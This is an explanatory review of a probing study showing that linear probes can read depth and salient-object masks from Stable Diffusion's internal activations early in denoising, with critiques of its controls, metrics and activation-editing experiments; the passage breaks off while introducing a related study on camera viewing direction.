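# Depth and salient-object representations inside Stable Diffusion: the probing study by Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg

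## The question, the image model and the linear probes

Stable Diffusion generates a picture to match a phrase the user types. It learned from flat images with captions, without being given distances or 3D shapes. Its pictures still look like views of a solid scene, with floors that recede and furniture that stands in front of walls. One explanation is that the network internally computes which surfaces are near and which are far, and uses this to build the picture. Another is that it has learned so many regularities among pixels (shadows sit under cars, distant hills look pale) that it can produce plausible depth without representing depth internally.

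In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tried to find out which explanation is right. The title comes from a phrase used in the argument over whether language models learn anything beyond patterns among words. The three Harvard researchers posted the paper in June 2023, revised it that November, and presented a short version at a workshop of NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. They trained very small predictors, known as linear probes, to read depth and the outline of the main object from the network's internal numbers, and then edited those numbers to see whether the picture changed.

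### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

The study uses version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, which starts from random noise in a compressed space and removes the noise step by step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, often took hundreds of GPU days to train, and used much of that computation on detail no viewer would notice. To reduce this computation, Rombach and colleagues split the job between two networks.

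One part of Stable Diffusion is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which compresses images and restores them. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the VAE shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 × 512 colour image therefore becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 array, called the latent, with 48 times fewer numbers than the original.

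The other network does the generating. It is a U-Net, so called because its layers first shrink the grid they work on and then enlarge it again. In training, the VAE encodes an image into a latent z, the training program adds a random amount of noise ε to it, and the U-Net has to predict that noise. The penalty is the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, ε_θ is the U-Net's prediction, y is the caption, and τ is a text encoder that turns the caption into vectors. Nothing in the formula refers to depth or to objects. If the network represents either, it does so because that helps it guess noise.

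To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure noise. At each denoising step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent and the program removes part of it. Chen and colleagues use 15 steps per image. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the latent into pixels.

The prompt enters the model through cross-attention layers. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, image features act as queries, and the encoded text supplies the keys and values. The layer compares the query at each image position with the key of every word, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to average the words' values for that position. In a self-attention layer, the queries, keys and values all come from the image features, so each position can draw on every other position.

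Chen and colleagues probe the self-attention layers. They also tried the convolutional layers, which combine only small neighbourhoods of the grid, and found that these generally represented depth more weakly. They attribute this to the need to see the whole image when judging depth. The convolutional layers' representation of depth improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8 and a 3 × 3 filter covered a good part of it.

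The U-Net has 16 self-attention layers, and their sizes matter for what a probe can read:

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention layers | Grid of positions | Channels per position | Image pixels per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 2 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 8 × 8 |
| Encoder 2 | 2 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Encoder 3 | 2 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 32 × 32 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 64 × 64 |
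| Decoder 2 | 3 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 32 × 32 |
| Decoder 3 | 3 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Decoder 4 | 3 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 8 × 8 |

"Encoder" and "decoder" here mean the shrinking and enlarging halves of the U-Net, not the VAE's encoder and decoder. The channels are the layer's activations, the numbers it outputs at one position while processing a latent.

### Salient objects and relative depth

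Chen and colleagues look for two properties of the scene, both of which they call depth. The first is a binary label that marks each pixel as part of either a salient object, one that stands out to a human viewer, or the background. The second is relative depth, a continuous value for how near each pixel's surface is to a single viewpoint, compared with the other pixels.

The yes-or-no label suits a portrait with a blurred background, where the person is the object and everything else is background. Relative depth adds finer differences, since the nose is nearer than the ears and a shoulder may be nearer than both. In a picture of a hotel room, the object label leaves out most of the layout. It might mark the bed as the object and the floor, curtains and far wall as background, although the floor alone runs from the viewer's feet to the back of the room.

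"Binary depth", their name for the object label, is a bit generous, because the most eye-catching object need not be the nearest. If a dog stands behind tall grass, the dog is the salient object even though the grass, which counts as background, is closer. A striking figure on a flat poster has an outline but no depth of its own. A probe that finds outlines is evidence that the network separates figure from ground, which it could do without representing distance. Only the relative-depth probe bears directly on 3D geometry.

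### 617 images with borrowed labels

To train a probe, the researchers needed images whose activations they could record and the correct answer for every pixel. They generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion, each from a different prompt and starting noise. The prompts came from part of LAION-Aesthetics v2, the collection of captioned web images on which CompVis had fine-tuned the model, so the probes were used on the kinds of scenes the model had seen in training. *From Pixels to Pictures*, a student replication by Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, also uses 617 images and gives "ZIGGY - EASY ARMCHAIR" as an example of a prompt.

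Chen and colleagues removed images with explicit sexual or violent content, and images with visible corruption, about a tenth of the set, because a depth model trained on natural photographs cannot label them reliably. They also removed images with little or no depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and any image in which their labelling model found no salient object. They split the remaining 617 images into 246 for training and 371 for testing. Most of these exclusions are sensible, but they narrow the claim to pictures in which outside models can already find an object and a depth map. The results give little evidence about what the network's activations hold when it draws a comic or renders a scene badly.

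A generated image has no true depth because it doesn't record a real scene, so Chen and colleagues used the outputs of other models as pseudo-labels. For salient objects, they used TRACER, a detector that Lee, Shin and Han (2021) presented in *TRACER* and built with particular attention to the edges of objects. For depth, they used MiDaS, which Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019) presented in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* and which estimates depth from a single image. A probe's score therefore measures how closely it agrees with TRACER or MiDaS, including their mistakes.

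MiDaS outputs inverse depth, so nearer surfaces get larger values. Surfaces 2, 4 and 8 metres away have inverse depths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Inverse depth changes twice as much between 2 and 4 metres as between 4 and 8, though the distance is half as long. MiDaS also doesn't fix the scale or the zero point, because Ranftl and colleagues trained it on sources that differ in both, from laser scans to 3D films. Its values are accurate relative to each other but, as *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) notes of such methods, have no metric meaning.

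Each probe takes its activations from one denoising step, but all the labels come from the finished image. A probe at step 2 therefore has to predict the depth map of an image that will be finished 13 steps later.

### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe is a weighted sum. The researchers freeze the network, record the activations of one layer, and train a set of weights that turns those activations into a prediction. Write a for the activations of a layer with c channels per position. The depth probe is

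depth = Interp(W a), where W holds c weights

and the object probe is

mask = Softmax(Interp(W a)), where W holds 2 × c weights.

Both probes multiply the activations at each position by the weights and add up the products. Interp then enlarges the resulting grid to 512 × 512 for comparison with the labels. The object probe produces two sums per position, one for "object" and one for "background", and Softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

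At a 1,280-channel layer, the object probe has 2 × 1,280 = 2,560 weights, though 1,280 would be enough because only the difference between its two sums affects the probabilities. The depth probe has 1,280 weights. At a 16 × 16 layer, each prediction covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and any finer detail in the enlarged map comes from smoothing between blocks. Chen and colleagues tried adding a penalty for abrupt changes in predicted depth, a common aid in depth estimation, but it made the probes worse because depth often jumps between neighbouring blocks of that size.

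A probe applies the same weights at every position, so it cannot compare a patch with its neighbours, and it cannot learn that objects tend to sit in the middle of the frame unless the activations already carry that information. Because each position serves as a training example, the 246 training images supply 62,976 examples at a 16 × 16 layer, although neighbouring ones resemble each other.

Training adjusts each probe's weights to reduce a loss. The object probe uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The depth probe uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few badly wrong pixels do not dominate the total. Chen and colleagues train a separate probe for every combination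 of 16 layers and 15 denoising steps, or 240 probes for each target, all with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes.

A linear probe is useful here because it is so limited. A large network could work out depth from almost any record of the image, as MiDaS does from pixels, so if one succeeded on Stable Diffusion's activations, the probe itself might have done the computation. A weighted sum can compute little on its own, so if it succeeds, the property must already be in the activations in a simple form. Chen and colleagues' project page describes the method geometrically. The activations at a position are a point in a space with one axis per channel, and training searches for the single direction along which depth increases. Linear probes are still in ordinary use. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies them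 to driving scenes, adding a constant term that Chen and colleagues' formulas lack.

Even a weak probe can perform well by chance when it has 1,280 channels as input. As a control, the researchers trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The performance of those probes can't come from anything the network learned.

The control does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, some channels might track how blurred each region will be. Blur correlates with distance in many photographs, so a probe could predict depth from those channels quite well, even if no later layer used them to place anything in the scene. A good score shows that the activations correlate with the finished image. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the activations during generation to test whether changing them changed the image.

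### Dice and RMSE

The study scores object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. If an object fills 100 of the 256 cells in a 16 × 16 grid, and a probe marks 80 cells, 60 of them correctly, the Dice coefficient is 2 × 60 / (80 + 100), or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. In this example, a probe that marked nothing would score 0, although its plain accuracy would be 61%. Marking the whole grid would score 0.56, so a middling Dice score is easy to get on a large object.

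The score for depth is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across pixels. If a probe misses three pixels by 0.1 and a fourth by 0.7, the average miss is 0.25 but the RMSE is 0.36, because squaring gives the large miss more weight. Lower is better, but what counts as a low score depends on the units of the labels, since multiplying labels and predictions by ten also multiplies the RMSE by ten.

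Chen and colleagues do not state those units. The README of their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *scene-representation-diffusion-model*, provides the trained probe weights for download but no scale for the depth labels. Ranftl and colleagues align predictions and labels in scale and zero point before they measure errors, but Chen and colleagues' paper does not describe this step.

The researchers seem to have rescaled the depth labels to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best depth probe on the random network, which served as the control, had an RMSE of 0.95 at the last step. If the labels ran from 0 to 1, that probe would have missed nearly every pixel by almost the full range, which is hard to believe of any trained probe. An RMSE of 0.95 fits the rescaled labels much better, because on that scale a probe that predicts 0 everywhere has an RMSE of exactly 1. An RMSE of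 0.5 would then leave a quarter of the variance in depth unexplained. The rescaling is an inference from one number, and the researchers have not confirmed it. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this uncertainty about units by scoring depth with correlation coefficients, which are the same in any units.

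## What the probes read, and how early in denoising

By the last of the 15 denoising steps, a weighted sum of the U-Net's activations reproduces most of what TRACER and MiDaS detect in the finished picture. Chen and colleagues report an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 for object masks and an average RMSE of 0.47 for depth, both from self-attention layers in the decoder half of the U-Net. One of their figure captions gives 0.50 for depth. They don't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter here. If the depth labels have a standard deviation of 1, an RMSE of 0.47 leaves about 22% of the variance unexplained.

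The predicted masks include human limbs and chair legs, even though the grid is 16 times coarser than the image in each direction. Depth is easier to read from some layers than from others. Of the coarser layers, for which Chen and colleagues list separate scores, a 16 × 16 decoder layer does best (0.474), the two 16 × 16 encoder layers come next (0.519 and 0.559), and the 8 × 8 bottleneck does worst (0.594). The convolutional layers represent depth more weakly and are generally worse for object masks too.

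### What the controls rule out

Chen and colleagues also ran the same kind of probe on the activations of a U-Net with random weights and of the self-attention layer inside the VAE.

| Activations | Denoising step | Dice (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained U-Net | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Trained U-Net | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
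| Random U-Net, best probe | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The random network's low scores make a chance fit unlikely, but this control is easier to beat than the gap suggests. If an object fills a quarter of the picture, a probe with no information could mark the whole frame as object and score 0.40, more than the random network's 0.30. Chen and colleagues also don't say which latents the random network processed. If it ran its own 15 steps from pure noise, its activations had very little to do with the labelled picture, and almost any trained network would have done better.

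The VAE comparison tests whether the latent already contains a depth map that the U-Net merely passes along. At step 5, the probes recover almost nothing from the VAE's layer. At step 15, they recover the salient object fairly well but depth still poorly. So the U-Net's activations hold depth in a much simpler form than the VAE's do. The finished latent must still contain the depth information, because the VAE's decoder turns it into the pixels from which MiDaS computes the label. An RMSE of 0.84 means only that a weighted sum over this one layer fails to extract depth. The VAE also learned from clean images, which did not prepare it for the noisy latents of step 5.

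Neither comparison accounts for position. In photographs, the subject is usually near the middle and the ground usually fills the bottom of the frame. A fixed depth map, near at the bottom and far at the top, would beat a guess of 0 everywhere, and a fixed blob in the centre would overlap many objects. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that their probes memorized locations, because the images show so many kinds of things, from animals to machinery. But different kinds of things can appear in the same part of the frame.

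A probe can use position only if the activations contain information about it, and they apparently do. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, split activations of the same version of Stable Diffusion into thousands of component directions. Some of these were active only at certain corners or edges, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that this is a by-product of their method. But the method processed each position separately, so it could not have distinguished a corner from the centre unless the activations there differed.

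One way to measure how much this matters is to predict the average of the 246 training depth maps for every test image and compute the RMSE. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline. Its RMSE is unlikely to be as low as 0.47 on scenes as varied as portraits and hotel rooms, though it might account for part of the difference between 0.95 and 0.47.

### Annotated photographs in place of borrowed labels

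The scores also do not show whether the activations track depth or only MiDaS's estimate of it. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, avoided this problem by using real, annotated photographs. Their classifiers predict the answers to yes-or-no questions about two marked regions of a photograph, such as whether region A is on average farther away than region B.

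Zhan and colleagues encoded each photograph with the VAE, added noise to the latent, and ran the U-Net on it with an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over regions A and B separately and subtracted one of the resulting vectors from the other. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary between its two classes, to answer the question from this difference, or from its absolute value where the order of the regions doesn't matter. For each property, they chose the best layer and noise level using 100 validation images and tested that choice on new ones. The depth test used 654 indoor photographs and 24,880 pairs of regions.

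They score the answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares Stable Diffusion with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and VQGAN, another image generator. Noise levels run up to 1,000, and low levels mean nearly clean images.

| Property | Best noise level for Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
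|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 60 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Same plane | 360 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| Object and its shadow | 160 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| Support | 120 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Perpendicular planes | 160 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 62.0 |
| Occlusion | 180 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| Material | 20 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

The depth result largely answers the objection about labels, because it doesn't use MiDaS. But the task is also easier than drawing a depth map. The annotations already outline the regions, and Zhan and colleagues kept a pair only if one region was at least 1.2 times as deep as the other, because people also find smaller differences hard to judge. Even VQGAN scores 91.8. Position could be a shortcut here too, since things lower in the frame are usually nearer indoors, and the only baseline is random guessing, which doesn't rule this out.

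Stable Diffusion does less well on material and occlusion than on the other properties. The occlusion task is to tell whether two separate patches belong to one partly hidden object, such as a sofa behind a monitor. This requires more than a depth map, which describes only visible surfaces. Zhan and colleagues don't settle whether the network represents material and occlusion poorly or a linear classifier is too simple to find them. The other networks do no better, so the weakness isn't specific to Stable Diffusion.

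The best noise level for reading depth was 60 out of 1,000, which is close to a clean image. The study is therefore good evidence that depth is readable, but not much evidence of how soon it becomes readable when the model starts from noise.

### Scene layout in the first few steps

Chen and colleagues' probes improve steeply over the first five steps and then level off. The object masks are almost as good at step 5 as at the end (0.84 against 0.85), while depth error falls a little further, from 0.53 to 0.47. In one example the probe outlines the salient object at step 2, and in another it recovers the layout of a hotel room by step 5. The images decoded at those steps look mostly like noise to a person. TRACER can't find the objects in them, and MiDaS fails on the hotel room until step 11.

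Kulkarni and colleagues, the San Diego students, got similar results on the same 617 images and also probed for shading, which they labelled with a model called Intrinsic. Their probes reached a Dice coefficient of 0.85 for objects and rank correlations of 0.71 for depth and 0.62 for shading, where 1 means the probe puts all pixels in the right order. The probes could read all three properties from around step 3, while VGG-16, a standard image classifier, could not identify the objects in the decoded images until after step 11. Because the two studies share images and labelling models, the second is more a check on the analysis than independent evidence.

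Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result slightly earlier, in a different kind of diffusion model. In *DAG*, they used real depth data to train a small multilayer perceptron, a nonlinear network, to predict depth pixel by pixel from the activations of several U-Net decoder layers at once. Their examples show stable depth maps from early in denoising. A nonlinear probe's success reveals less than a linear probe's about how the network stores depth, and Chen and colleagues point out that a linear probe is enough in Stable Diffusion. Diffusion models often draw rooms with implausible geometry, and Kim and colleagues used the predicted depth to correct this during generation, so a model can evidently produce an incoherent scene even when depth can be read from its activations.

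Tinaz and colleagues studied the first of 50 denoising steps. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set, here 5,120. They matched directions to object names by comparing where each direction was active with object masks in 40,000 generated images. Then, for 5,000 new prompts, they predicted where each object in the prompt would appear in the finished image.

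At the first step, when the U-Net has received only noise and a prompt, the predictions from its bottleneck overlapped the true masks with an intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of about 0.26. For a single pair of masks, this corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.41. The predictions gave a rough location but fell well short of an outline. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of denoising, and Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the composition is mostly final by then. They measured only at the first, middle and last steps, so the composition could have settled well before the middle, as Chen and colleagues' curves suggest.

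### Early compared with the model's own estimate

In the study's most striking result, a probe recovers the hotel room's layout by step 5, while the depth model MiDaS fails on the same room until step 11. The comparison favors the probe, which reads the network's activations, while MiDaS gets a picture decoded from a latent that is still full of noise. The U-Net also predicts this noise at every step, and subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the finished latent. Chen and colleagues did not run the outside models on images decoded from that estimate.

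In training, a noisy latent is a mixture of a clean latent z and noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Solving for z, with the U-Net's prediction ε̂ in place of the true noise, gives the estimate:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

When ᾱ_t is 0.1, the latent is 0.32 parts picture to 0.95 parts noise, and an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.3 in the estimate of the clean latent. Early estimates are therefore poor. A network that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average of all the clean latents that could have produced the noisy one. Averaging blurs texture but keeps whatever the candidates have in common, which may include the layout. Tinaz and colleagues looked at this estimate at the first step and saw no visual trace of the final scene, but they judged by eye and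 did not train a readout on it.

The estimate cannot hold information about the final picture that the activations and the noisy latent lack. Anyone who had the activations, the noisy latent and the prompt could calculate ẑ_0 from them without any other knowledge of the picture. (The prompt belongs on the list because later layers of the U-Net read it again.) Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If y is the final depth map, a the activations, u the prompt, and I the amount of information one thing carries about another, then

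I(y; ẑ_0) ≤ I(y; a, z_t, u) ≤ I(y; z_t, u)

The right-hand part holds because the U-Net computes its activations from the latent and the prompt, so the activations can't contain information that those inputs lack. In this strict sense of information, the early presence of depth is trivial, because the sampler that Chen and colleagues used adds no fresh noise along the way. The starting noise and the prompt therefore determine the finished image, including its depth, before step 1. Inside the network, the depth becomes easier or harder for a simple readout to extract.

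A probe on the activations can beat a readout of the network's estimate just because the activations hold the same information in a form that is easier to read out. To show that the activations contain information the estimate does not yet contain, the two readouts must be equally flexible and equally well trained, and a readout given both the activations and the estimate must predict better than one given the estimate alone.

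In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) ran this test on MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, which generate human movement from text. Movement suits the test because the correct answer can be calculated exactly from the joint positions, without a labelling model. Ghorbani was looking for hidden physical knowledge, and the usual comparison seemed to reveal it. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on MDM's best layer predicted the final motion's balance better than either a linear probe on the estimate or the balance calculated directly from the estimate.

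Most of that advantage disappeared once every readout had the same tuning. The table gives R², the share of variance that a readout explains, at 20% of denoising. The MDM figures are for its 50-step version.

| Model and property | Calculated from the estimate | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of a layer | Tuned readout of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM, balance | 0.784 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
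| MotionDiffuse, balance | 0.124 | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| MDM, fall rate of jumps | 0.152 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| MotionDiffuse, fall rate of jumps | 0.289 | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

Adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01 on any model, both for balance and for whether the body is in flight. To check that the test could detect such a small gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in MDM's activations. For balance, the test detected a signal worth only 0.005 in R².

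The exception is how fast a jumping body falls. For this property, MDM's layers added about 0.08 to what the estimate showed, but the gain shrank to about 0.04 by 40% of denoising and to 0.02 or less by 60%. On MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits. So a diffusion model's layers can contain information before its estimate shows it, but in these models they did so for only one property and for less than two-thirds of denoising.

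The MotionDiffuse result for balance is the most relevant to Stable Diffusion, because both models predict noise. Calculating balance directly from the early estimate explains 12% of the variance, while a trained readout of the same estimate explains 82%. Running MiDaS on decoded clean-image estimates would therefore be fairer than running it on noisy latents, but could still badly understate what the estimates contain. To avoid this, a readout would need to be trained on enough estimates from each step. In a pilot with 64 prompts, Ghorbani found that the small training set reversed the result of the comparison between layer and estimate.

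The nearest test on images concerns quality rather than depth. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) trained probes on the activations of several image generators, including Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, to predict how standard evaluation models would score the finished picture. For a score of how well the picture matches the prompt, the rank correlation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was 0.28 at 5% of denoising, 0.76 at 10% and 0.98 at 20%. When they instead decoded the clean-image estimate at 20% and scored it with the evaluation model, the correlation was about 0.52.

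The comparison that appears to clearly favor the activations was far from equal. The probes trained on about 450,000 generated images per model, while the evaluation model had no training on blurry, half-finished ones. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also predicted the quality of finished images, using early cross-attention maps. Ghorbani, who discusses both studies and the depth probes, found no earlier work that compared a probe with an equally tuned readout of the model's own estimate. Nobody appears to have run that comparison yet for depth in an image generator.

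## Whether the model uses what the probes read

Good probe scores do not show whether Stable Diffusion uses the depth and outlines that the probes read. A researcher can test this by changing the activations until the probe gives a different reading, letting the network continue, and checking whether the picture changes to match. Viégas and Wattenberg had already worked on such a test with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

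Such a test can mislead if the edit changes more than it should. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) rate edits from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the intended property, and selectivity, which is how little it disturbs others. They edited whether BERT, an older language model, represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. In BERT's last layer, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every activation up or down by the same amount, scored 0.89 for completeness and 0.40 for selectivity. A method that moved activations along the directions of linear probes scored 1.00 and 0.72. In the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, the ranking reversed.

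### Editing activations during generation

Chen and colleagues made five shifted object masks for each of their 371 test images, moving the mask a random 90 to 120 pixels left or right and another 90 to 120 up or down. They then generated each image again with the same prompt, starting noise and weights. At each chosen layer, they paused the network and used Adam, a standard optimiser, to adjust the layer's activations until the frozen probe's output matched the shifted mask. The network then resumed with the edited activations, which altered the input to every later layer and step.

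For objects, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg edited the nine self-attention layers in the decoder half of the U-Net at each of the first five denoising steps, a total of 45 edits per image. Edits late in denoising could not effectively move the object. For depth, they shifted the whole MiDaS map in the same way, filled the empty strips with the values at the map's edge, and edited all 16 self-attention layers at the first three steps. In a preliminary study, editing for more steps hardly changed the result.

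### How far the objects moved

TRACER's masks of the edited images overlapped the shifted masks with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original masks. For depth, the median RMSE against the shifted map was 0.63 after editing, compared with 1.02 for the original map. The text gives 1,855 edits (371 times five) for each property, but a figure caption gives only 1,851 for objects. TRACER may have found no object in the other four images, which would hardly affect the median.

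A worked example gives a sense of the Dice scores. Take a square object 300 pixels wide and a target 100 pixels to the right and 100 down. The old and new positions share a square of 200 × 200 pixels, so

Dice = 2 × 200² / (300² + 300²) = 0.44

which is close to the unedited baseline. For a score of 0.69, the shared square must be about 249 pixels wide, so the object is still about 51 pixels off on each axis. On this reading, a typical edit moves the object about halfway.

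Changes in an object's size or shape also lower the score. A square centred exactly on the target but only 218 pixels wide would also score 0.69. The median therefore doesn't show whether an object moved only halfway, or reached the target but became smaller or changed into a different object.

The depth result looks a little better when compared with the probes' own accuracy. Even on unedited images, the average probe error at step 5 was 0.53, so an edit that changed the probe's reading perfectly could still be expected to miss the target by about that much. The edited images missed by 0.63.

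However, the depth test shifts the depth map sideways and down, which mostly changes where things are in the frame and hardly changes how near they are. If an edit moved the main object but left the network's treatment of distance alone, the RMSE would probably still fall. The 0.63 is therefore good evidence that the edits control layout but weaker evidence that they control depth.

A second experiment changes depth values more directly. Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth values to another place in the depth map, so that the map held two objects at the same distance, and then made the copy progressively farther away. A second object appeared at that place in the generated picture and receded as they increased its depth. In one example it also shrank, partly because the researchers had shrunk the copy in the map to respect perspective. The blur that appeared in two other examples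 is stronger evidence that the model uses depth, because a depth map doesn't specify blur. The researchers made these maps by hand and report only examples, without a success rate.

Chen and colleagues also moved the object mask in small steps and generated a picture for each position, producing a sequence of a motorbike travelling across the frame. Their project page shows similar sequences for container plants and a shoulder bag. These sequences demonstrate control over the image, but they were made by editing the object mask, so they provide no evidence about how the model uses depth.

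### What an unedited baseline leaves open

The prompt, noise and weights stayed fixed, so the edits must have caused the changes in the pictures. The changes were also specific, since a random disturbance might ruin an armchair but would rarely move it towards a randomly chosen target.

It is less clear that the probe's direction mattered. Each edit pushes activations one way at positions the object should newly cover and the other way at positions it should vacate, which also creates an outline on the grid. The network might place an object inside almost any such outline, whichever channels carried it. Applying the same outline with the same strength along a random direction would test this, but Chen and colleagues compared their edits only with no edit.

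Sanghavi's *From Edges to Depth* (2026) did use random directions as a control, on a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Removing the direction read by a linear depth probe raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing random directions barely changed it at most layers. But deleting what a probe reads is bound to raise its error. Sanghavi acknowledges this and says the result doesn't show that the model uses depth to classify. Chen and colleagues' outcome measure is better in this respect because they looked at the finished picture instead of the probe's error.

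One weakness of the scoring is that TRACER and MiDaS supplied the labels for the probes and also scored the edited images. If some kinds of blur made MiDaS overestimate distance, a probe trained on its maps would learn to track blur, an edit guided by that probe would add blur, and the MiDaS score would wrongly show a successful change of depth. Objects do move in the published examples, so shared errors can't explain all the results. A different depth model or human judges would have given more reliable scores.

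### Adam and the direction of the edit

With Adam's usual settings, the edits are not quite shifts "on the feature axis identified by linear probes", although the project page describes them that way.

Write a for the activations at one position and w for the frozen weights of the depth probe, so that the reading is w · a. The activations at that position affect the loss L only through this reading. The gradient is therefore

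∂L/∂a = r w

where r is a single number for the position, set by how far the prediction is from the target. Enlarging the map to 512 × 512 blends neighbouring readings, which changes r but not w. For the object probe, w is the difference between the "object" weights and the "background" weights. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of r w, so it would move the activations exactly along the probe's direction.

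Adam rescales each channel separately. For channel i, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, corrects both for their start at zero, and changes the activation by

−α m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient in channel i is r wᵢ, and wᵢ never changes because the probe is frozen. So m equals wᵢ times the running average of r, which we can call R, and √v equals |wᵢ| times the root of the running average of r², which we can call S. If ε is negligible, the change is

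−α (wᵢ R) / (|wᵢ| S) = −α (R / S) sign(wᵢ)

The size of the weight cancels, so every channel with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, however many updates Adam makes. *Adam* (2014), in which Kingma and Ba introduced the optimiser, shows the same cancellation when the whole gradient is rescaled. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states the version needed here, in which each coordinate has its own constant scale.

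For example, if a probe gives two channels weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and its reading has to rise by 1, the smallest edit follows the probe's direction and raises the channels by about 1.10 and 0.12. Adam raises both by 1, so the second channel, which has little effect on the reading, moves about eight times as far as in the smallest edit.

The argument depends on Adam's ε, because an unusually large value would bring the edits back towards the probe's direction. The typical value is 10⁻⁸, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025). If the loss is an average over pixels, each position in a 16 × 16 grid accounts for 1/256 of it, so an error of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01 give a gradient of about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times the typical ε. Chen and colleagues name Adam in the paper but don't give ε, the learning rate or the number of updates. The README on Ecosyste.ms refers readers to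 a notebook for the details.

How much this matters depends on the probe's weights. If they follow a bell curve centered on zero, the angle between the signs and the weights is about 37 degrees. For every unit the edit moves along the probe's direction, it also moves about three-quarters of a unit at right angles, which does not affect the probe's output. If 50 of 1,280 channels shared nearly all the weight equally, the angle would be about 79 degrees, and most of the edit would lie outside the probe's direction. Chen and colleagues released their probe weights, so anyone can calculate the actual angles.

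None of this undoes the main result. A procedure guided only by the probe moved objects towards chosen places, and that would be surprising if the probe had found something irrelevant. But the experiment doesn't isolate the probe's direction as the cause, because the sideways part of the edit may have done some of the work. The fix is cheap. For a target reading y at one position, the edit

a′ = a + (y − w · a) w / ‖w‖²

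reaches the target with the smallest possible change and stays on the probe's direction. Running it beside the Adam edits, and beside random edits of equal size, would show how much the direction contributes.

### Viewing direction in eight models

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) included controls of this kind in a study of a different property, the direction from which a camera views two objects. Each scene in the main test has a red sphere and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts its zoom and aim so that both centres stay at the same pixels. A probe therefore can't use the spheres' positions and has to rely on their sizes, the shading, the shadows and the floor.

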